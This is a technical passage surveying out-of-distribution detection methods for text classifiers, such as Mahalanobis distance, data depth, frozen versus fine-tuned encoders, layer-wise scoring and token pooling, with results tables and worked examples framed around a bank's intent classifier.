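Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the results to the geometry of the embeddings. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150, the 150 class means were almost at right angles to one another, with an average cosine of 0 (standard deviation 0.08). Their lengths were nearly equal, at 19.75 ± 0.23, and query embeddings pointed in almost the same direction as their class mean, with an average cosine of 0.96. The CNN's class means pointed in more similar directions to one another, with an average cosine of 0.35.

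If every ID query lies close to one of 150 class means, the ID queries occupy roughly 150 of the embedding's 768 dimensions. They vary very little in the other 600 or so, and Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so an OOD query that deviates even slightly in those dimensions gets a high score. For example, a deviation of 1 in a direction with a variance of 0.01 adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but only 1 to the ordinary squared distance. This fits their finding that ordinary distance did far worse than every version of Mahalanobis distance they tried, including the one with a single mean.

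The geometry is probably not the whole explanation. The CNN lacked it but still gained from Mahalanobis distance on two of the three datasets.

It also seems to conflict with what Ren and colleagues found in their image classifier, where the directions with the most variance separated ID from OOD inputs and the rest mostly added noise. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, suggest both patterns are real. They recomputed the distance for several image models using only some of the directions. Some models came close to their best results with a few high-variance directions, while one vision transformer got its best results mainly from low-variance directions. A builder therefore can't assume that the low-variance directions are noise.

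### How many examples a covariance matrix needs

Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate. For embeddings of 768 numbers, Σ has 295,296 distinct entries. An estimate from n reference texts has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 independent directions, so with fewer than 769 texts the estimated variance is exactly zero in some directions and the estimated matrix has no inverse. Subtracting a separate mean for each of K classes raises the minimum number of texts needed for an inverse to 768 + K.

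*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that detection on ROSTD was poor when the covariance was estimated from only 60 queries. When the covariance matrix has no inverse, software often uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions with no observed variance. In a fine-tuned RoBERTa, those may be the directions in which OOD queries stand out.

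Estimating the covariance matrix well takes more texts than making it invertible. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the true variance is 1 in all 768 directions. With 1,536 texts, the smallest estimated variance will be about 0.09, which inflates squared deviations in that direction nearly twelvefold. With 7,680 texts, it will be about 0.47. CLINC150's 15,000 training queries are a reasonable number by this standard, but a bank with fifteen intents and 50 examples of each would have only 750 texts, too few to make the matrix invertible.

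The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses α from the reference set to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. In the first two-dimensional example v is 2.125, so α = 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44. The two texts' squared distances change from 2.25 and 9 to 2.36 and 5.14. Their order stays the same, but the low-variance direction counts for less. At α = 1 the ranking is the same as with ordinary distance.

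*ReMaD* instead drops the directions with the least variance and keeps enough of the others to account for 95% of the total. This removes noise in some models, but if Podolskiy's account is right, it could also remove the signal in a fine-tuned transformer. Shrinkage keeps every direction and is the safer default. But according to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), it cannot fully correct the distance when the useful signal lies in high-variance directions, where Mahalanobis distance gives deviations little weight. Relative distance is worth trying in that case.

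### Whether to normalise the embeddings

Normalising the embeddings can be essential for nearest-neighbour methods. When Sun and colleagues left it out on ImageNet, the share of OOD images that the detector accepted rose by 61 percentage points. The ID images had longer embeddings than the OOD images, so their embeddings lay far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

Mahalanobis detectors traditionally use embeddings as they are. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) argue that these embeddings violate the Gaussian assumption. In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors have nearly equal lengths. A vector of 768 independent standard Gaussian values has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Müller and Hein found that in many image models, embedding lengths varied much more than a Gaussian would allow, both within and between classes. In one model, short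 embeddings got low anomaly scores and long ones got high scores, whether the image was ID or OOD, so the detector missed OOD images with short embeddings.

Their fix is to normalise every embedding before computing the means and covariance, and to normalise the embeddings of new inputs too. They tested it on 44 ImageNet models with five OOD datasets. With 95% of ID images accepted, the average share of OOD images accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. Two of the three exceptions had a training recipe that already kept embedding lengths regular. Normalised Mahalanobis distance also beat nearest neighbours, which accepted 48.9% of OOD images on average. Sun and colleagues reported the opposite ranking using different networks, so neither result shows which distance is better in general.

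Janiak and colleagues vary the degree of normalisation by dividing each embedding by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 normalises it fully. The best β differed between models and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They choose β using only ID data, from two measurements of the embeddings: how many directions the points around a typical embedding spread into, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. Across twelve image models, the average error was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β, so most of the small gain came from full normalisation.

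*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a term to the normalised distance for the variance of an image's distances to the class means. An ID image tends to be close to one class mean and far from the others, so its distances vary a lot, while an OOD image's distances are more even. Adding this term improved detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

None of these three papers tested text. Normalisation may well help less with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, because the lengths of its class means on CLINC150 differed by only about 1%. Embedding lengths may vary more in other encoders. To check, a builder can plot the anomaly scores of held-out ID texts against their embedding lengths. If the two rise together, normalisation is worth trying.

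### An alternative based on data depth

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, object that Mahalanobis distance assumes a Gaussian and depends on inverting a matrix that is unreliable when data are scarce. Their detector, TRUSTED, uses data depth instead, a measure of how central a point is within a cloud of points. It works as follows:

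1. Average the text's embeddings from all layers of the transformer.
2. Select the reference texts to which the classifier gives the same label as the new text.
3. Draw a random direction and project all these embeddings onto it, so that each becomes a single number.
4. Find the share of reference texts on each side of the new text, and keep the smaller share.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many directions and average the results.

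A text in the middle of the cloud has a depth near 0.5 and a text outside it has a depth near 0, so the anomaly score is the negative of the depth, and computing it requires no covariance matrix. For example, if five reference texts fall at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 along one direction and the new text falls at 4.5, then 4/5 of the reference texts lie below it and 1/5 lie above it, so that direction contributes the smaller share, 0.2.

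Colombo and colleagues tested three encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on four ID datasets, covering film reviews, newsgroup topics and types of question. They repeated the training with different random seeds and saved each model at several stages. Most of the OOD texts came from entirely different datasets. Averages over 1,440 configurations were:

| Score | Embedding | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
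| MSP | None (uses class probabilities) | 0.897 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis | Last layer | 0.938 | 19.8% |
| Mahalanobis | Average of all layers | 0.812 | 40.2% |
| Depth | Last layer | 0.926 | 37.8% |
| Depth (TRUSTED) | Average of all layers | 0.970 | 15.4% |

TRUSTED has the best average scores because it combines depth with averaged layers. Averaging layers made Mahalanobis distance much worse, but on the last layer alone, Mahalanobis distance did better than depth, which had almost twice the FPR95. Mahalanobis distance also did better on the question dataset, with an AUROC of 0.990 against 0.976, and on RoBERTa models trained for more than 10,000 steps.

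The two-dimensional example suggests why depth might work poorly on the last layer. If the reference embeddings there are Gaussian, the text at (3, 0) has a depth of about 0.11 and the text at (0, 1.5) about 0.23. The first text is therefore more anomalous by depth, as it is by ordinary distance. Most random directions include much of the high-variance axis, and the spread along that axis obscures deviations along the low-variance one. If a fine-tuned transformer separates OOD texts mainly along low-variance directions, random projections will weaken that separation.

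### Memory and search cost

Colombo and colleagues also object to the computation needed to invert Σ. The number of operations grows with the cube of the embedding's size. For 768 numbers it is about 450 million, roughly what the base version of RoBERTa needs to process five tokens, and the builder inverts Σ only once. The objection matters more if the builder concatenates the embeddings of all twelve layers. The matrix then has 9,216 rows and takes up about 340 megabytes, and inverting it takes 1,728 times as many operations.

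A Mahalanobis detector for 150 intents stores one matrix and 150 means, about 2.8 megabytes, however large the reference set is. A nearest-neighbour detector stores every reference embedding, which takes about 46 megabytes for CLINC150's 15,000 training queries and 3.1 gigabytes for a million texts. Comparing a new text with all 15,000 queries takes about 11.5 million multiplications, far fewer than RoBERTa needs to embed it. With a million reference texts, the search takes about as much computation as embedding a nine-token message. For larger sets, approximate search can find close neighbours without checking every embedding.

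The builder can also store only a random sample of the reference set. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of ImageNet's training images, and the share of OOD images accepted rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. But ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class, so about ten per class remained. One per cent of CLINC150's training queries would be 150, or one per intent on average, and a random draw would leave some intents with none. A bank with a small reference set should keep all of it, or at least sample each intent separately.

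## Choosing between a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder

A builder who wants to measure distances must first choose an encoder to produce the embeddings. A frozen encoder is a pretrained model, such as RoBERTa, whose weights the builder leaves unchanged. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the builder's labelled texts. The bank needs a fine-tuned encoder to sort messages into intents, and reusing its embeddings for detection adds almost no computation. But fine-tuning changes the embeddings, which can make distances more or less reliable for detecting unfamiliar text.

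### Results with and without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders using RoBERTa-base. In seven of their nine tests, the ID texts were posts from 20 Newsgroups and the OOD texts came from another dataset: film reviews (SST-2 or IMDB), sentence pairs (MNLI or RTE), image captions (Multi30K), news items (NewsCategory) or the out-of-list queries in CLINC150. The eighth tested a background shift, with IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD. For the ninth, a near-OOD test, they split NewsCategory's categories into ID and OOD groups.

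They fine-tuned the encoder for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with each of three objectives:

- Cross-entropy alone.
- Task-adaptive pretraining, which first trains the model to predict hidden words in the ID texts and then uses cross-entropy.
- Supervised contrastive learning, which adds a term to cross-entropy that draws together the embeddings of texts from the same class.

The table gives the share of OOD texts that the detector accepted when it accepted 95% of ID texts. The fine-tuned columns show the best of the three objectives.

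| ID and OOD texts | Nearest neighbour, frozen | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0% | 39.3% | 0% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups, IMDB | 1.9% | 22.7% | 1.2% | 15.0% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 21.0% | 74.1% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| NewsCategory, unseen categories | 84.5% | 46.5% | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The frozen encoder outperformed the fine-tuned one on every test except the one with unseen news categories. On that test, contrastive fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.816 to 0.925 and the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.550, barely above chance, to 0.877.

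The perfect scores reflect the choice of 20 Newsgroups as much as the use of frozen encoders. Its posts average 289 tokens and most of the OOD texts are far shorter, so length alone might separate them. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports nearly perfect results on the same kind of test with a different method, a likelihood ratio. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) also used the short film reviews of SST-2 as ID, with OOD texts from unrelated datasets. Freezing still helped there, but Mahalanobis distance accepted 35.8% of OOD texts with the frozen encoder, compared with 48.8% with the fine-tuned one.

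### How one cluster becomes many

Uppaal and colleagues explain the reversal by the way fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings:

1. In the frozen encoder, all the newsgroup posts form a single cluster. The means of the 20 topics are only about 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post lies 4.3 degrees from the mean of its own topic. The topics therefore overlap almost completely, but texts from other datasets form separate clusters elsewhere.
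2. Fine-tuning splits this cluster by topic. After one epoch, the topic means are about 90 degrees apart.
3. A foreign text now passes through layers that have learned to sort posts into topics. It matches none of them well, so it lands in the gap between the topics it most resembles.
4. From there, its distance to the nearest topic may be no greater than that of an unusual newsgroup post, and the detector accepts it.

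The nearest-neighbour results fit this account. With a fine-tuned encoder, detection stayed strong until k reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 posts. It then declined because even an ID post's k-th neighbour was in another topic's cluster. The frozen encoder has only one cluster, and its results held up at larger k.

The same gaps between classes make near-OOD texts easier to detect. In the frozen encoder, news items from unseen categories sit among the ID items, on average only 0.1 degrees further from the nearest class mean. One epoch of cross-entropy training increased that difference to about 12 degrees. Moving into a gap makes a text easier to detect if it used to lie in the middle of the cluster, but harder if it used to lie far outside it. This is also why Podolskiy and colleagues got such good results on unseen intents with a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

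### General features that fine-tuning weakens

Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on four background shifts and four semantic shifts. The background shifts paired SST-2 with IMDB, and toxic-comment data from Twitter with Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, using each dataset in turn as ID. The semantic shifts used unseen classes from two news datasets, CLINC150 and ROSTD. With the base version of RoBERTa and 95% of ID texts accepted, the average shares of OOD texts accepted were:

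| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Mahalanobis, frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 32.8% |

On average, the choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of distance, but results varied widely between dataset pairs. With SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, the frozen Mahalanobis detector accepted 0.01% of OOD texts and the fine-tuned one accepted 91.3%. With Jigsaw as ID and tweets as OOD, even the frozen detector accepted 73.7%.

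Chen and colleagues think fine-tuning erases general information that the classifier does not need. To test this, they saved the encoder at several points during fine-tuning on SST-2 and trained small classifiers to predict from its embeddings how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became harder to predict as fine-tuning went on, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell too. Length is an obvious way to tell the two datasets apart, since IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19.

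In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar et al. (2022) had already given a theoretical reason to expect such distortion. They proved that fine-tuning a simplified linear network changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. The classification head adapts to the changed features and then works badly on inputs that depend on the unchanged ones. They propose training the head alone first, so that the encoder changes less during full fine-tuning. Their experiments measured accuracy on shifted images, not detection.

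Chen and colleagues tested this remedy on out-of-distribution detection. It reduced the fine-tuned Mahalanobis detector's error on background shifts from 81.0% to 60.3%, which supports the idea that lost features cause the problem. But the detector's error on semantic shifts rose from 33.9% to 41.6%.

Some systems may not need to detect background shifts. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, do not treat SST-2 and IMDB as OOD relative to each other, because a sentiment classifier can label both. Chen and colleagues reply that accuracy tends to drop on background-shifted texts, so rejecting them is the cautious choice when mistakes have serious consequences.

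### Contrastive fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder with one of two contrastive losses added to cross-entropy. They reasoned that tighter, better separated classes would make OOD texts easier to detect by distance.

The supervised contrastive loss compares each text in a training batch with all the others. If z_i is the normalised embedding of text i, and p is another text of the same class, the loss for that pair is

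−log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

where a runs over every other text in the batch and τ is a temperature. This is a softmax over texts instead of classes, and the loss is small when text i is much more similar to its classmates than to the rest. Zhou and colleagues object that the loss provides almost no further push once the classes are moderately well separated.

Their alternative, the margin-based loss, uses squared distances between unnormalised embeddings h. It has a part for pairs from the same class and a part for pairs from different classes:

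L_pos = Σ_i (average over same-class texts p of ‖h_i − h_p‖²)

L_neg = Σ_i (average over other-class texts n of max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²))

The total contrastive loss is (L_pos + L_neg) / (dM), for embeddings of d numbers and a batch of M texts. The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. If the two fraud reports farthest apart have a squared distance of 4, and no other class has a pair farther apart, then ξ = 4. A fraud report and a cheque order at a squared distance of 1 then add a penalty of 3 to the loss, but at a squared distance of 6 they would add none.

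Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on four ID datasets (SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, a set of questions sorted by type) and took OOD texts from other tasks. With 95% of ID texts accepted, the average shares of OOD texts accepted were:

| Training loss | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 35.0% | 7.3% |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 46.3% | 10.5% |
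| With margin-based loss | 33.7% | 1.7% |

Only the margin-based loss helped, and classification accuracy hardly changed. Most of the gain came from SST-2, where the Mahalanobis error fell from 18.3% to 0.6%.

The benefit mostly disappeared on near-OOD texts. When Zhou and colleagues held out one class of 20 Newsgroups or TREC-10 as OOD, the margin-based loss raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by only about 0.01, and no method reached 0.80. On TREC-10, the detector accepted 61.3% of OOD questions with this loss, up from 56.1% without it.

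Later comparisons were less favourable. Uppaal and colleagues applied Zhou's method to 20 Newsgroups and found that it accepted fewer SST-2 reviews than plain cross-entropy (1.5% against 8.7%) but more NewsCategory items (38.3% against 23.4%). The frozen encoder accepted none of either. In Chen's tests, the margin-based loss reduced the average Mahalanobis error on background shifts from 81.0% to 51.7% but increased it slightly on semantic shifts. The loss is a reasonable improvement for a builder who must use the fine-tuned encoder, but it is not a substitute for a frozen encoder.

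### Stopping early

Another compromise is to fine-tune for fewer epochs. Uppaal and colleagues tracked both accuracy on the ID task and OOD detection. The results below use cross-entropy training and Mahalanobis distance, again with 95% of ID texts accepted.

| ID and OOD texts | Epochs | ID accuracy | OOD texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 1 | 79.1% | 22.1% |
| | 4 | 85.1% | 23.8% |
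| | 10 | 85.8% | 28.5% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 1 | 93.8% | 25.4% |
| | 4 | 93.8% | 49.0% |
| | 10 | 93.9% | 61.8% |
| NewsCategory, unseen categories | 1 | 74.5% | 62.6% |
| | 4 | 86.0% | 52.0% |
| | 10 | 89.0% | 47.9% |

On IMDB, stopping after one epoch was clearly better, because training for nine more added only 0.1 points of accuracy and more than doubled the detection error. On 20 Newsgroups, four epochs gave nearly all the accuracy, but early stopping could not prevent most of the increase in detection error, which rose from 0% to 22.1% in the first epoch. On unseen news categories, stopping early made the Mahalanobis detector worse, although the nearest-neighbour error barely changed between the first epoch (48.1%) and the tenth (48.9%).

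Developers without OOD examples can stop fine-tuning when accuracy on held-out ID texts levels off. Freezing the encoder and training only a classification head would avoid the damage fine-tuning does to OOD detection, but Uppaal and colleagues found this inadequate for 20 Newsgroups. The head reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

### Using both encoders

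A detector can also use both the frozen and the fine-tuned encoder. GNOME, a detector by Chen and colleagues, computes a Mahalanobis distance in each. It standardises each distance by subtracting the mean distance of held-out ID texts and dividing by the standard deviation of those distances, then averages the two results. For example, suppose the held-out ID texts' distances have a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 50 in the frozen encoder, and a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 20 in the fine-tuned one. A text with distances of 900 and 160 has standardised distances of 4 and 0.5, so its score is 2.25.

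GNOME accepted 36.9% of OOD texts on background shifts and 36.1% on semantic shifts, close to the better Mahalanobis detector in each case. Averaging the distances from two separately fine-tuned encoders did not achieve this (the rates were 81.4% and 30.8%), which suggests that the gain comes from combining different kinds of features. GNOME requires a second encoder pass for every message.

### A rule for choosing

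The choice depends mainly on the labels available and the kind of OOD text the builder expects:

| Labels | Expected OOD texts | Suggested detector |
|---|---|---|
| No | Far-OOD | Frozen encoder, with nearest neighbours or a single mean |
| No | Near-OOD | Frozen encoder with nearest neighbours, though many OOD texts may get through |
| Yes | Far-OOD | Frozen encoder for detection, fine-tuned encoder for classification |
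| Yes | Near-OOD | Fine-tuned encoder, with nearest neighbours or class means |
| Yes | Both, or unknown | Average of the standardised distances from both encoders |

The bank has labels and will receive requests for unsupported banking services as well as for recipes. CLINC150 is the closest public test. On its out-of-list queries, Chen's fine-tuned Mahalanobis detector accepted 12.3%, GNOME 14.9% and the frozen detector 73.3%. The bank should therefore start with the encoder it has already fine-tuned, and add the frozen one only if its own tests show that the fine-tuned detector accepts far-OOD messages.

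The evidence that fine-tuning harms far-OOD detection comes from BERT and RoBERTa models with at most about 355 million parameters, as do the results for contrastive losses and early stopping. Even in that range, detection performance depends on the encoder. On Chen's background shifts, the frozen Mahalanobis detector accepted 29.9% of OOD texts with RoBERTa-base but 58.7% with RoBERTa-large. None of these experiments covers decoders fine-tuned to generate a class label.

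The advice against frozen encoders for near-OOD text may be too pessimistic for newer models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports that a single-mean Mahalanobis detector on CLINC150 reached an AUROC of 0.791 with frozen BERT and 0.903 with frozen Qwen3-4B, a decoder with four billion parameters. The Qwen3-4B score is still below the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues got by fine-tuning a much smaller RoBERTa with labels.

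## Building a detector on hidden states across layers and tokens

The frozen and fine-tuned detectors above usually reduce a message to one embedding from the encoder's last layer. For a ten-token message in RoBERTa-base, this reduces 92,160 hidden-state values to 768. Using the full set could help because earlier layers may still hold information that fine-tuning has removed from the last one, and some tokens may be unusual even when the average over all tokens is ordinary.

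Every method in this section needs the model's hidden states, so none of them works if an outside provider hosts the model and returns only text or probabilities.

### Scoring every layer

Darrin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, computed three anomaly scores at each layer of an encoder fine-tuned on the film-review excerpts of SST-2. The AUROC varied widely between layers, and the last layer was rarely the best. The most useful layers also changed with the OOD texts, so a builder who doesn't know what will arrive can't pick the best one in advance. Their method therefore uses all the layers:

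1. Compute the embedding of the new text and of every reference text at each layer.
2. At each layer, score the new text against each class, for example by its Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. With 12 layers and 150 intents this gives a table of 1,800 scores.
3. For each class, combine the 12 layer scores into one.
4. Take the lowest of the 150 results as the text's anomaly score, since an ID text should fit at least one class.

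Step 3 matters most. Averaging the 12 scores is simple, but layers differ in scale, so the average can hide an unusual score at a layer where scores are small. Suppose ID texts of one class typically score 100 at layer 1, 400 at layer 6 and 1,000 at layer 12, with standard deviations of 5, 50 and 200. A new text that scores 130, 400 and 1,000 averages 510 across these three layers, close to the usual 500, although its score at layer 1 is six standard deviations too high.

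The alternative is to fit a second anomaly detector on the layer scores of the reference texts, so that it learns which combinations of scores are normal. One option is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the reference texts at random values of randomly chosen layer scores. An unusual text gets a high anomaly score because it ends up alone after a few splits. Both stages can be fitted without OOD examples.

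Darrin and colleagues tested this on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with about 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in four languages. The table gives averages for two of the underlying scores. The cosine score is the cosine distance to the closest reference text. "ID flagged" is the share of ID texts flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts.

| Layers used | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Mahalanobis, ID flagged | Cosine, AUROC | Cosine, ID flagged |
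|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 25% | 0.92 | 22% |
| All, averaged | 0.74 | 59% | 0.93 | 25% |
| All, isolation forest | 0.94 | 19% | 0.94 | 12% |
| All, data depth | 0.81 | 44% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Best single layer, chosen with OOD labels | 0.95 | not reported | 0.97 | not reported |

With an isolation forest, the method slightly outperforms a plain last-layer distance, but combining layers carelessly does much worse than using the last layer alone.

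The 0.99 for cosine distance with data depth should be treated with more caution, because the paper's formula compares each reference text with a reference set that includes it. Each text's closest match is therefore itself, at a distance of zero in every layer, so the second detector gets no information about how ID texts normally vary. Anyone who copies the method should leave each text out of its own comparison, or fit the second detector on held-out ID texts, and check whether the advantage remains.

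The isolation forest had mixed results on intent data. It raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.77 to 0.90 on CLINC150 but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.68 on HINT3. The 0.77 baseline on CLINC150 also looks weak. Darrin and colleagues use a separate covariance matrix for each class, and CLINC150's 100 training queries per intent are too few to estimate one. Podolskiy and colleagues got 0.984 with a single shared matrix. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the bank should try a shared matrix before adding more layers.

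Sharing one matrix per layer across all intents also reduces memory use from about 4.2 gigabytes to about 28 megabytes for a 12-layer encoder with 150 intents. The isolation forest adds roughly a millisecond per text.

A builder who wants a single layer but has no OOD examples can use held-out known classes instead. The bank could leave three of its intents out of the reference set and out of fine-tuning, score their messages at each layer, and choose the layer that best separates them from the other intents. Repeating this with different held-out intents would show whether the choice is stable. The test covers only near-OOD messages, so the chosen layer may still work poorly on recipes.

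### Weighting the tokens

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts in which each token is represented by two numbers. ID texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both average about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can tell them apart.

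Their method starts from another way of writing the squared Mahalanobis distance, as a sum over directions w_j:

D = Σ_j (w_j · z̄ − w_j · μ)²

Here z̄ is the average of the text's token vectors and μ is the mean of the reference set. AP-OOD keeps this form but learns the directions and replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average that differs for each direction. Token s, with hidden state z_s, gets the weight

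exp(β w_j · z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w_j · z_t)

Tokens that point along w_j get more weight, and β controls how much more. At β = 0 all tokens get equal weight, and if there are also as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Let a_ij be the weighted average of reference text i projected onto w_j, and let m_j be the same quantity computed over the tokens of all reference texts together. Training adjusts the directions to minimise

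L = (average over texts i of Σ_j (a_ij − m_j)²) − Σ_j log ‖w_j‖²

The first term makes the reference texts similar to one another along every direction. Shrinking every direction to zero would also bring this term to zero, and the second term prevents that. The transformer stays frozen. A new text's anomaly score is the sum of its squared differences from the m_j, up to a constant.

In the two-token example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. An ID text's tokens have projections of 2 and −2, with weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average is 1.93. Since m is also 1.93, the ID text's score is 0. Both tokens of an OOD text have projections of 0, so its score is 1.93², or about 3.7.

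Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on two generation tasks. The first used PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder transformer fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles from the XSUM dataset, with other news sites, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as OOD data. The second used an English-to-French translation model trained on WMT15, with eight OOD sets that included legal, medical and religious texts, film subtitles and online discussions of news. They fitted each detector on hidden states from either the encoder, which reads the input, or the decoder, which writes the output. The table shows the average share of OOD texts each detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of ID texts.

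| Detector | Summarisation, encoder | Summarisation, decoder | Translation, encoder | Translation, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | – | 63.2% | – | 77.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 39.7% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60.6% | 39.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 27.8% | 32.3% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| AP-OOD | 4.7% | 16.3% | 75.3% | 70.4% |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words it generated. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map in-distribution embeddings close to a single point and uses an input's distance from that point as the score.

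AP-OOD outperforms Mahalanobis distance on summarisation, with most of the gain on texts that resemble the reference set. With encoder states, Mahalanobis distance accepted 92.2% of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles as in-distribution, while AP-OOD accepted 12.9%. Mahalanobis distance accepted only 2.4% of Reddit posts, which left little room for improvement.

On translation, AP-OOD again has the best averages, but it still accepts 70% of OOD texts, which makes it of little practical use. On one set of news sentences, it accepted more than 94% with either kind of hidden state. Learned pooling can only use differences that the hidden states contain, and a model trained on a broad mixture of sentences may represent another news sentence much as it represents its training data.

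The "unsupervised" results also relied on some OOD data. Hofmann and colleagues trained the detector on ID texts alone, but chose β and the number of directions by testing each setting on outliers from general web text. In a separate test of β with encoder states on summarisation, the share of OOD texts accepted as ID rose from 4.0% at β = 0.25 to 18.2% at β = 2. At the smallest nonzero β they tried, the share was 25.4% with encoder states, still better than Mahalanobis distance, but 53.9% with decoder states, which is worse than Mahalanobis distance. A builder with no outliers to test on may therefore not get the full gain.

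The detector has about as many parameters as a covariance matrix. Scoring a text takes longer than with Mahalanobis distance but much less time than running the encoder. Training is more demanding because it uses every token's hidden state. Storing all the hidden states in 32-bit precision would take about 164 gigabytes for the 100,000 reference texts that Hofmann and colleagues used, at 400 tokens per text and 1,024 numbers per token.

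Hofmann and colleagues found learned token weights hard to interpret as an explanation of why a text is OOD. When they examined outputs by hand, they could seldom trace the anomaly to a few tokens.

AP-OOD was also tested on a small decoder, Pythia-160M, with the model's general training corpus as ID data. It accepted 55.8% of OOD texts on average, compared with 76.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 59.3% for perplexity.

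### Following a text's path through the layers

Mathematical problems pose a different difficulty, because the answers to very different questions can be short strings of numbers that look alike. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore look at how an answer's distance from the reference set changes between layers. Their score, trajectory volatility, takes three steps:

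1. Fit a mean and a covariance matrix to the reference set's embeddings at each layer.
2. Compute the new answer's Mahalanobis distance at each layer.
3. Average the absolute changes between neighbouring layers.

Suppose one answer's distances from the reference set over four layers are 10, 12, 11 and 12, and another's are 10, 18, 6 and 11. Both average 11.25, and the second answer is closer to the reference set at the last layer. But its distance changes by an average of 8.3 between consecutive layers, compared with 1.3 for the first, so trajectory volatility ranks it as far more anomalous.

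Wang and colleagues report that their method detects OOD inputs in mathematical reasoning better than embedding distances do. It stores one matrix per layer, like a layer-by-layer Mahalanobis detector. Some trajectory scores lose their advantage when ID and OOD texts have the same length, so a builder should test a score on length-matched texts before relying on it.

### Sparse autoencoder features

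The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because a model can represent many concepts in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct h from it:

z = max(0, Wh + b), ĥ = Dz

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as references to company earnings.

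Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a detector on the features of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight decoders from Google. They used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer:

1. Run the text through Gemma and convert every token's hidden state at each layer into features.
2. Average each feature over the tokens.
3. Discard features that are active in a large share of all text, since they reveal little about the domain.
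4. At each layer, keep the ten features with the highest averages, and record only which ones they are.
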